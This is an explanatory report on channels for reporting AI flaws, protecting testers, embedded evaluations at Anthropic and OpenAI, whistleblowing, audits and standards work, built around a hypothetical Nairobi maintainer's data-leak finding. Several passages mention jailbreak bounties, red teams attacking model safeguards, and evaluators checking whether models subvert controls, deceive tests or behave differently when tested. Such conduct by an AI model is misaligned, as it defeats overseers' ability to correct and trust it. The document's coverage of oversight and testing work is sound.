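Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels at all. The systems also differ in what they accept and how much they ask. These are six of the 12:

| Reporting system | Whose AI it covers | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
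|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bounty | Google's | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | No | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Anyone's | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone's | No | 15 | 53 |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | Yes | 7 | 19 |

People who send reports wanted short forms, but recipients wanted detail. Developers told the researchers that a model's name isn't enough, because the same model may behave differently in another version or mode, or through another company's product. The maintainer should give the model's name, version and mode, and say how she reached it. She should also include her exact question, the library's settings, and her result of six leaks in 200 conversations. She should say that the customers were invented, and attach no real customer data.

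Some evidence, notably sexual images of children, is illegal to hold or send whatever the finder's intentions. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, had guidance on what to do in that case, which testers of image models might badly need.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form with six required fields, to reduce the duplication. It can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases, and a finder can also download the report and send it herself. This would save the maintainer a lot of typing, but companies may still not reply.

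A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports. It gives her a better chance of an answer if her flaw falls within its scope. Google distinguishes four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its bounty programme, while complaints about a model's content go elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered vetted testers up to $25,000 for a single technique that would get a model to answer a whole set of dangerous questions, such as ones about biological weapons. These programmes direct outsiders towards failures that the companies already worry about. The maintainer's leak involves personal data, so it resembles an ordinary security flaw, but the company could reasonably decline to pay on the grounds that her library supplied the data.

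### What the finder risks

Computer-misuse laws punish people who get into systems without permission. Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 provides for up to three years in prison for someone who infringes security measures to gain access they know is unauthorised. The maintainer has little to fear from such laws for her tests so far, because she used her own database and an account she pays for. Her riskiest test would be to try her question on the furniture shop's live chatbot to see whether real customers are exposed. That test would also be the most likely to convince the shop, but if it worked, she would have obtained a stranger's address without the shop's permission.

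American law could matter as well, since many AI companies are in the United States. The Department of Justice decided in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it doesn't bind prosecutors in Nairobi. Because it concerns security flaws, someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias can't be sure that it applies.

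US copyright law also forbids circumventing technical locks on protected works, with an exemption for some security research. Researchers asked for a further exemption for testing AI systems for problems such as bias. The Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, largely because it thought the difficulties the researchers described came from companies' control over accounts rather than from the copyright rule.

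That control is probably the maintainer's biggest problem. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Her 200 attempts to extract addresses look much like an attack to an automated monitor. If she lost her account, she could no longer test her library with a model her users depend on, whereas a professor in the same position might have to postpone a paper.

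The same paper lists subtler effects, based on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. Some testers chose milder problems than the ones they thought important, or shared results only with close contacts. Connections at a company seemed to help people get into its research programme. Informal discussions can't show how common any of this was. But all of these pressures would affect someone more if they had no institution or friends in San Francisco.

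### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution or loss of their accounts. The 2024 paper proposed that AI companies offer a legal safe harbour, under which they would not sue people whose research followed the company's disclosure policy, and a technical one, under which they would not suspend those people's accounts for that research. To keep criminals from using research as an excuse, a company could let trusted universities or non-profits vouch for testers, or give suspended users a proper appeal. The maintainer isn't affiliated with a university, so she would have to find a non-profit willing to vouch for her or rely on the appeal.

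*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) extended the proposal beyond protecting testers to handling the flaws they find. It called for standard flaw reports and agreed rules for testers, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. Some of the same people built FLARE-AI as an attempt to provide the standard reports and the shared system.

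In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, published safe-harbour terms written for AI research. A company that adopts them treats good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, promises not to sue, and sets aside conflicting parts of its terms of service.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy, 2022 | Federal charges over good-faith security research | Lawsuits, suspended accounts, other countries' prosecutors |
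| Safe-harbour proposal, 2024 | Lawsuits and suspensions by the company tested | Prosecution, claims by third parties, testing before release |
| *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, 2025 | The above, plus standard reports and wider distribution | Any legal duty to repair the flaw |
| HackerOne's AI terms, 2026 | Testing of the adopting company's own AI systems | Companies that haven't adopted them, systems that belong to others |

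The maintainer tested three companies' models. If only one of the companies had adopted such terms, those terms would protect her for only a third of a single study. Her experiment on the furniture shop's chatbot would also need the shop's consent, because the AI company can't authorise her to look at the shop's customer data. A law could cover the AI companies and the shop at once. A voluntary promise is much quicker to obtain, and for a tester who mostly fears losing her account, a promise from the company that provides it may be enough.

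None of these measures gives her a right to know what happened to her report. She may publish her results once the agreed period is over, or earlier if she is willing to give up the company's goodwill and perhaps its bounty. A sensible first version would describe the failure, the rate and the change to her library, but withhold the exact question until other maintainers had caught up, though nobody could check her claim until then.

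### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can test only what a company sells. They can't see whether its staff already knew of a leak or what a model did during training. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting selected organisations see some of this from inside.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator that also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged its own employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Syzov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026) reports that the company can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and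 details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, instead set out narrower pilots with four organisations. Transluce, one of the four, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

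| Assessor | Access | Right to publish | Company redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Its own assessments, without a company veto | Narrow categories fixed beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed questions | Two reports, with restrictions on what employees tell it | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
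| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | One report, on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that its team will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish useful information that an OpenAI engineer gives the team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

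Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on their requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.

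The other two pilots differ in whom they serve. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's pilot "seems a lot like" contract work.

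Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, such as an engineer with doubts about a safeguard, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. By December, Nightingale's researchers were warning that the limits might leave Apollo without a definite answer (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

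Anthropic's written terms look better, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report from inside the company, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about risk. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is far broader than the categories it announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun two months earlier.

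METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what that evidence showed. These terms were better than those for METR's review of an earlier document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed that entire review, although it made no redactions.

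### Why companies limit access

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. It said its redactions to METR's report targeted information that could speed up other AI developers. If faster competition is dangerous, as many people at AI companies believe, secrecy can serve safety as well as profit, but an outsider can't tell which of the two a given redaction serves.

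Companies also want time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a period, and software companies have long had one under coordinated disclosure. The delay is reasonable as long as it ends. It makes less sense for a finding that can't be fixed, such as evidence that a company's tests can't detect deception, because waiting then mainly postpones embarrassment.

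Cotra (2026) makes a more basic argument against secrecy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an assessor could simply confirm or reject. An embedded team's verdict therefore depends partly on private expert judgement. Other experts need the evidence to dispute the verdict and gradually agree on standards.

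The commercial argument hardly applies to the maintainer, who used a public product and learned none of the company's secrets. The companies have a better argument about outsiders like her, which is that a promise not to suspend researchers would also protect people who only claim to be researchers. Vouching and appeals solve most of that problem, although somebody has to pay the staff who run them.

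Embedded assessors cannot replace her either. Apollo's team could spend four months studying whether a model resists its controls without ever sending it a sample row from a parcel database.

### Employees who report a danger

An engineer at an AI company may know about a flaw long before any assessor does, but her confidentiality agreement may discourage her from mentioning it. For example, she might see a colleague close the maintainer's report after a single try and find that nobody will reopen it.

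California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models (the most capable ones, defined by the computing power used to train them) from silencing or punishing certain employees who report dangers. It protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with the power to investigate inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send a monthly update to anyone who uses it.

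A few leaked addresses fall far below that threshold, and the engineer may not work on critical incidents. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she told the authorities about the leak and reasonably believed that it broke a privacy law. Neither law covers the maintainer, who doesn't work for the company.

The engineer would be in a stronger position in the European Union. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of EU rules in many fields, including data protection, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act itself from August 2026. The directive protects contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. An organisation with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on the substance within three months. The engineer may also go straight to the authorities,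 but she may go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. If her employer then dismisses her, it has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

Both systems are meant for breaches of law or severe danger. An engineer who believes that a lawful safeguard is badly designed and will fail about 3% of the time has the least protection, although a safety committee would want to hear this concern.

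### Who could carry out an audit in Illinois

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first US state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike an embedded assessment, the audit won't depend on an invitation from the company.

Part of the work should be familiar to engineers who audit banks' computer systems. AI companies publish frameworks that describe how they will test and protect their models. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, for example by finding out whether the monitoring system ran on every training job or was switched off for a week because it slowed things down, and who could copy the model's files. Bank auditors already answer such questions from logs, access lists and interviews, and could learn to do so at an AI company fairly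 quickly.

They would be much less qualified to judge whether the promised measures were enough, because that requires knowing how a dangerous capability shows up in a test and how a model might behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic asks its evaluators to have this expertise and to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says repeatable tests also matter (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

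Few people meet both requirements, since the usual way to learn about frontier models is to work for a company that makes them and accept its shares. METR is an obvious candidate, but in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it said it had never claimed to audit anything or provide meaningful oversight, and offered to support other auditors instead. It may see its role differently now that it works inside two of the companies.

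A mixed team is probably the most practical arrangement for 2028. Systems auditors would establish what the company did, and specialist evaluators would judge whether it was adequate. The team could also sample outside flaw reports, including the one from Nairobi, and check how many times the company tried each question before closing the report.

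## Ways of bringing engineers into policy work

An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company kept its promises, but only after others have written the rules. Engineers who want to influence the rules can join a standards committee, take a government job, respond to a public consultation, test a system for a public authority, or work through a professional body. These channels differ in who can take part, who pays for the engineers' time, how early they can give advice, whether anyone has to respond to it, and how independent of an employer they can be.

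Suppose the Nairobi maintainer wants to turn one lesson from her work into a rule. The rule would require software that connects a language model to a database to search, by default, only the records that the person asking is allowed to see.

### From a draft standard to EU law

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, and individuals take part through them. The maintainer would start at the Kenya Bureau of Standards, a full member of ISO, and ask to join whichever national committee deals with AI. If that committee liked her idea, the bureau could propose a new standard to the international committee for AI. Its member countries would vote, and the proposal would fail unless several of them promised experts to work on it.

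The experts would write a draft and revise it until the committee's members broadly agreed. National bodies would then have twelve weeks to vote and send comments. The draft would pass if two-thirds of the committee's participating countries that voted supported it and no more than a quarter of all votes were against it. The committee has to record a response to every comment a country sends, so the maintainer would get a response only if Kenya adopted her comment as its own. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years.

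The finished standard would be voluntary. For the AI Act, the EU relies mainly on standards from the European committee JTC 21, partly because the existing ISO standard for managing AI didn't match what the Act requires. The first of these standards, EN 18286, took more than three years from the Commission's request to a citation in law.

| Stage of EN 18286 | Date | Who could influence the text |
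|---|---|---|
| Commission requests standards for the AI Act | May 2023 | The Commission and EU governments |
| JTC 21 writes the draft | Until autumn 2025 | Experts sent by national bodies and a few recognised organisations |
| Public enquiry | October 2025 to January 2026 | Anyone, through a national body |
| Revision and publication | July 2026 | JTC 21 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | October 2026 | The Commission, which may accept or reject the text |

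Committee members made most of the decisions during drafting, when outsiders had little influence. Some national bodies charge for a place on their committees, and they rarely pay experts for their time, so an employer usually does. That helps to explain why companies and consultancies hold so many places on JTC 21. The EU funds a few organisations to represent people who would otherwise go unrepresented. One of them, Small Business Standards, appoints experts on behalf of small firms and covers the experts' costs, which helps a small software company in Lisbon but not a developer in Kenya.

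The public enquiry was more open. BSI, the British member of CEN, lets anyone who registers on its website read and comment on European drafts for free, although a British committee decides which comments to pass on. By that stage the basic approach is hard to change. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed delayed AI standards that pass the enquiry to skip the usual second vote and go straight to publication. This got standards out sooner, but an engineer who misses the enquiry may now have no other chance to comment.

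### Individuals and working code at the IETF

People take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as individuals, and neither they nor their employers have a vote. David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, described its method in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code".

Anyone can post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, to the IETF the same day they write it. The draft expires after about six months unless its author updates it. If a working group adopts it, participants argue about it on a public mailing list until the group's chairs judge that they have reached rough consensus. The rest of the IETF then has at least two weeks to comment, and a steering group reviews the text before publication. To reach the highest grade of standard, a specification needs at least two independently written programs that follow it and work together.

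Pete Resnick explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) that a group may overrule an objection only after addressing the reasons for it. By his account, five people in favour and a hundred against can still amount to rough consensus if the group has answered every technical objection from the hundred. An engineer who thinks the chairs ignored her argument can appeal, and few other channels so strongly oblige anyone to answer her.

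The maintainer would need to adjust her proposal, because the IETF standardises how computers exchange messages and doesn't usually deal with a library's default settings. But one of its standards, OAuth, lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password, and engineers have posted drafts about extending it to AI agents. She could propose a way for a model's query to carry the user's permissions to the database. Bringing a library that already does this would help her case more than a letter from an ambassador.

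The IETF's mailing lists are free, but it charges for its three meetings a year. It waives the fee for people who attend online and can't afford to pay. It doesn't pay participants for their time, and large network and software companies employ many of the most active ones. Participants formally speak only for themselves, but employees may still want their managers to approve of what they say.

Following an IETF standard also does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Companies adopt IETF standards because their software needs to communicate with other software. If the large database companies adopted the maintainer's proposal, it might protect more customers than a clause in EN 18286 would, but nobody could fine a company for ignoring it.

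### NIST's attempt to widen the entrance

NIST has been trying since 2025 to involve more people before formal committee work begins. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* explains that this is difficult because the people NIST consulted wanted AI standards as soon as possible but also wanted expertise from a much wider range of people, which normally slows the work.

NIST asks the public which topics to tackle, publishes an outline for each topic it chooses, and revises a draft through further rounds of comment. It then submits this "zero draft" to a standards body as a proposal. People can contribute by email or at listening sessions hosted by outside organisations. NIST also gets input from a standards working group and its own AI consortium.

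The pilot covers two of the four topics that NIST first offered. For the first, public documentation of AI models and datasets, NIST published a full draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. The draft for the second, testing and evaluating AI systems, was still an outline at the end of July.

The maintainer could have taken part from Nairobi, since NIST doesn't require an employer, a nomination or an American address. She could also have emailed her comments while the text was still easy to change. But NIST promises only to consider comments, and it expects standards bodies to change the drafts further. Most of the experts making those changes will be people whose employers pay for them to take part, and she won't be among them. Neither draft had reached a standards body by the end of July, so we don't yet know how much of the public's contribution will be kept.

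ISO, IEC and the UN's ITU also called for more inclusive AI standards work at a joint summit in Seoul in December 2025. The EU-funded programme StandICT has gone further by giving individual European specialists grants for their standards work. A grant would probably do more to help an unpaid maintainer take part than another invitation would.

### A year in Congress

TechCongress, a non-profit in Washington, pays engineers to leave their jobs and advise members of Congress for most of a year. It has placed 130 fellows since 2016, according to its *About Us* page. Fellows work much like ordinary congressional staff, reading bills, meeting interested groups and advising colleagues. This means they can point out unworkable clauses before the public sees them.

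TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists only 15 fellows for 2026, nine of whom have AI among their subjects. One works on AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz, and another works on AI and national security for Senator Eric Schmitt. According to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*, the 2026 round paid mid-career fellows $96,720 a year and early-career fellows an annual rate of $73,500, so many experienced software engineers would have to take a pay cut to join.

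TechCongress has stricter rules on independence than most of the other channels. It takes no money from corporations, including technology companies, and no funder supplies more than a quarter of its budget. Fellows must sign a statement that they have no conflicts of interest, including through their partners' finances. A fellow could still be lenient towards a company she hopes to work for next year. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* says about a third of fellows return to industry, mostly in policy jobs, while a third stay in government and a third join civil society groups or think tanks. The organisation says elsewhere that over two-thirds remain in the "public sector", which is consistent with these figures only if the term includes civil society groups and think tanks.

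Members of Congress can ignore their fellows' advice, and TechCongress admits that fellows rarely get a law passed during the fellowship. Applicants must be US citizens or belong to a group of immigrants who arrived as children, and they have to live in Washington. Applications next open in summer 2027 for fellowships starting in January 2028.

### Testing AI for governments in London and Brussels

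The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. It tests leading AI models before release and reports the results directly to officials who make decisions, so its engineers can affect policy without attending a forum.

In September 2026 the AI Security Institute was recruiting for a team that attacks the safeguards on AI models. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*. A special technical allowance makes up two-fifths to half of this, because the basic civil service salary for the same grades is much lower. The team shares its findings with AI companies, British officials and other governments, although the advertisement lists no requirement for any of them to act on the findings.

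The institute may offer such jobs to people of any nationality, which is unusual for security work in government. But it asks applicants for research experience with language models and a record of peer-reviewed publications. The advertisement lists experience of writing production-quality code among the things that strong candidates "may also have". Research scientists typically choose the questions, while research engineers build the systems to answer them. A security engineer with ten years' experience defending a hospital's network could be very useful to this team but might not get an interview.

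The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, it has over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a lower figure for the staff who evaluate models, perhaps because of a different date or a narrower definition. Either number is small for an office with well over 100 responsibilities.

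The EU AI Office has found recruitment difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office hired 27 "technology specialists" in two early rounds. The European Commission (2026) expects to fill about 40 more contract posts during 2027, including lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists. EU institutions normally hire only EU citizens. Engineers the office hires will help apply an existing law, though the office also has some influence over the guidance and codes of practice that explain it.

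### American government engineers after 18F

The United States has hired and dismissed government technologists on a much larger scale. 18F, a team inside the General Services Administration (GSA), helped other agencies build and buy software. It had worked on about 450 projects in ten years, including the Internal Revenue Service's free online filing system. On 1 March 2025, staff received an email saying that 18F was "non-critical" and would close. About 90 people lost their jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025).

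The closure was a small part of the cuts. Almost 20,000 technology workers left the federal government during 2025, and that December the administration announced Tech Force, a programme to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists for two-year terms. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) gives the pay as $150,000 to $200,000, compared with a starting salary of $86,000 in Washington for the earlier Digital Corps programme.

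Recruitment was slow, with ten people at work by May 2026 and about 60 by June. In mid-November the head of the government's personnel office said the number was "just about 500", or half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Officials blamed long onboarding procedures and unfamiliar hiring rules, and one said that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring harder. By then the programme had brought in about one technologist for every forty who left in 2025.

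| Programme | People | Length of post | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, 2026 | 15 | 10 to 12 months | $73,500 or $96,720 a year |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows, 2026 | 17 | One year | Not stated |
| Digital Corps, 2024 | 70 | Can lead to a permanent post | From $86,000 in Washington |
| 18F, when it closed in 2025 | About 90 | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Talent Surge, October 2023 to October 2024 | About 250 | Not stated | Not stated |
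| Tech Force, November 2026 | About 500 | Two years | $150,000 to $200,000 |

The figures for the AI Talent Surge and the Digital Corps come from LawAI's *US Tech Force*. The figure of 17 innovation fellows comes from GSA, which placed them in ten agencies, including NIST.

Most of these people are not policy advisers. Tech Force recruits build and secure the government's own systems, and the personnel office planned to have some of them look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. Such work could still improve AI policy indirectly. For example, an official drafting a rule on AI logs could learn from a colleague who keeps such logs, if the official asks while the colleague still works there.

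Independence is a bigger concern. 18F told other agencies that its staff, as federal employees, had no conflicts of interest. Tech Force has about 40 partner companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, which help train recruits and can lend managers to the government. The Justice Department has allowed these managers to keep deferred pay from their companies, which worries ethics specialists. A manager on loan from a cloud company, for example, could face a conflict of interest if her team had to choose a cloud supplier. Few managers had arrived by May, so the concern then was mostly about the programme's design.

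### Writing to a consultation

Far more engineers can take part in a consultation than in a fellowship, and it takes an evening instead of a year. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three AI consultations, in Australia, Colombia and the United States. The American one concerned AI models with public weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analyses a much larger American consultation on the government's AI Action Plan.

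| Consultation | Open for | Responses | Per million people | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | Nine weeks | 510 | 19 | Individuals, 36% |
| US, open models, 2024 | Five weeks | 326 | 1 | Individuals, 74% |
| Colombia, 2024 | Nine days | 73 | 1.4 | Academia, 58% |
| US, AI Action Plan, 2025 | Five weeks | 10,068 | 30 | "Civil society", including individuals, 97% |

The Australian percentages cover the 447 responses that the government published. The Action Plan percentages exclude 485 comments that the researchers judged unserious, off-topic or too vague.

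Engineers submitted comments, but nobody knows how many. Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort the Action Plan comments into "Big Tech", "Small Tech" and "Civil Society". The model put one comment under Big Tech because a Microsoft engineer had written it. The researchers sensibly moved it to Civil Society because the engineer was giving a personal opinion, but that category also included PepsiCo, universities and thousands of worried artists. In the consultation on open models, some anonymous commenters gave only their occupation, such as "systems engineer". Colombia came closest to a useful count because its form asked about expertise, and 19% chose a category that combined privacy, cybersecurity and defence.

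The way officials run a consultation can also discourage people from responding. The American request for comment on open models contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the announcement, and at least one person had trouble finding it.

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments acknowledged the comments but none was truly responsive. Colombia published its final text six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno by email that it had included relevant contributions, but it didn't identify any. Australia did better, publishing a response that took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous individual, among others.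 It also set up a temporary group of experts that sat until September 2024. Aaronson and Moreno relied mainly on what governments published, so they could have missed changes that officials didn't explain.

Comments on the AI Action Plan seem to have had unequal influence. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the submissions with those in the finished plan and found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. It gave less space to individuals' worries about how AI would affect their lives. Technology companies and their investors had sent under 3% of the comments that Carvão and colleagues kept. The administration may have agreed with the companies from the start, so the similarity doesn't prove that they persuaded it. Still, it suggests that many more comments from engineers wouldn't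 have had much effect on their own.

When an American agency proposes a binding regulation, it has to consider the public's comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can overturn the regulation if it doesn't. Officials have no such duty when they ask for ideas for a report or a plan, as they did in both American cases. An engineer with time for only one submission should therefore probably wait for a proposed regulation and show which clause will fail, using a test that officials can repeat.

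### When the authority that commissions a test can act on it

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine electronic voting systems that the state had already approved. The computer scientists Matt Bishop and David Wagner led the review, which covered systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Red teams tried to break into the machines while other teams read the source code. Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip 13 years earlier, led the team that read Sequoia's code. Other reviewers examined the manuals and checked whether voters with disabilities could use the machines.

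The red teams had only a few weeks, but they found ways to compromise all three systems. Bowen published the reports and held a public hearing on 30 July. On 3 August she withdrew the state's approval of all three systems, then approved them again with conditions. Most polling places could use only one Diebold or Sequoia touch-screen machine, mainly so that voters with disabilities could vote without help. Counties had to follow stricter security procedures, and many voters went back to paper ballots.

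The manufacturers and some county officials complained that the tests were unrealistic. The testers had manuals, source code and unlimited access to the machines, while a real attacker would have to get past seals, locks and poll workers. The objection is partly right, because an attack that works in a laboratory might not work on election day. But some insiders would have the same knowledge and access, and the testers had probably missed other flaws because their deadline was short.

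The findings led to a decision because Bowen had commissioned the tests herself and had the legal power to withdraw approval. She also had a deadline, because California's rules required six months' notice before an election and the presidential primary was on 5 February 2008. If she had waited another week, the old approvals would have stood for that vote. The state paid for the work, and the manufacturers had no veto over the reports. Many of the testers were academics, so the case is better evidence for commissioning independent security testers than for hiring working engineers.

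In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran a very different exercise with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. They invited 54 specialists from nine Asian countries to test four language models for cultural bias, in English and in their own languages. More than 300 other people took part online. Most of the 54 came from fields such as linguistics and sociology, which suited the subject. The organisers published their methods and results in 2025 so that other testers could use them. But the authority had no approval that it could withdraw, and the companies could decide for themselves what to change.

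NIST held an exercise in October 2024, also with Humane Intelligence, at a security conference in Virginia. WIRED reported in August 2025 that a few dozen people spent two days attacking several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. They also tested NIST's guidance on AI risks, and some found parts of it too vaguely defined to be useful. The guidance needed this kind of practical criticism. But the exercise ended shortly before the change of administration, and NIST had not published the report on it when WIRED's article appeared. People involved told the magazine that NIST feared a clash with the incoming government.

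The two exercises took skill and probably a good deal of effort, but no official had promised beforehand to publish the results and make a decision by a fixed date. A government that buys an AI system for its benefits office could make that promise, because it can refuse to launch the system until the supplier has fixed the problems the testers found.

### Whether professional bodies speak for engineers

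Professional bodies have staff, official standing and policy committees, which individual engineers lack. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, originally a body for electrical engineers, are based in the United States and have members worldwide. BCS is Britain's chartered institute for IT. The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) is an association of national computing societies, so individuals belong to it only through those societies.

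ACM and the IEEE sent comments on the American AI Action Plan. ACM's US policy committee asked for clear documentation of data sources, algorithms and decisions, so that users and oversight bodies could trace how a system reached a result. It also asked for a way for people harmed by AI to obtain redress. Carvão and colleagues group these proposals with those of civil-rights organisations, well apart from technology companies' calls for light regulation. This is some evidence that a professional body for computing won't simply repeat what its members' employers want.

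The IEEE also writes standards, including one on the transparency of autonomous systems, and individuals can join many of its working groups. BCS has argued that people who build AI for high-stakes uses should meet professional standards and be accountable for them. BCS may well be right, but it awards professional qualifications and would gain members if employers began to require them. IFIP has adopted a code of ethics based on ACM's, which its member societies can use in countries where ACM has little presence.

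None of the four can claim to represent practitioners in general. ACM has roughly 100,000 members, equal to about 0.2% of the world's developers by SlashData's count, and many of them are academics or students. The IEEE is several times larger, but many of its members work on power grids, electronics and other subjects outside software. Small volunteer committees usually write the policy statements without a vote of the full membership. Volunteers tend to be people with time for committee work, which favours professors and senior staff over system administrators who are regularly on call.

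Professional bodies can make the more modest claim that people with relevant knowledge wrote the statement and that no single company controlled it. To justify a larger claim, a body could survey its members on a draft rule, publish the results by occupation and employer, and report the disagreements. It could also nominate working engineers for forums such as the UN Dialogue, which accepts people only with a letter from an organisation. A nomination would cost the body almost nothing, but the engineer would still need money for airfare.

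### The channels compared

| Channel | Who may enter | Who pays for the time | Stage | Must anyone answer? | Independence from an employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC | People accepted by a national body, and anyone at the public enquiry in some countries | Usually the employer | Drafting, or late at the enquiry | Yes, for comments from national bodies | Often weak |
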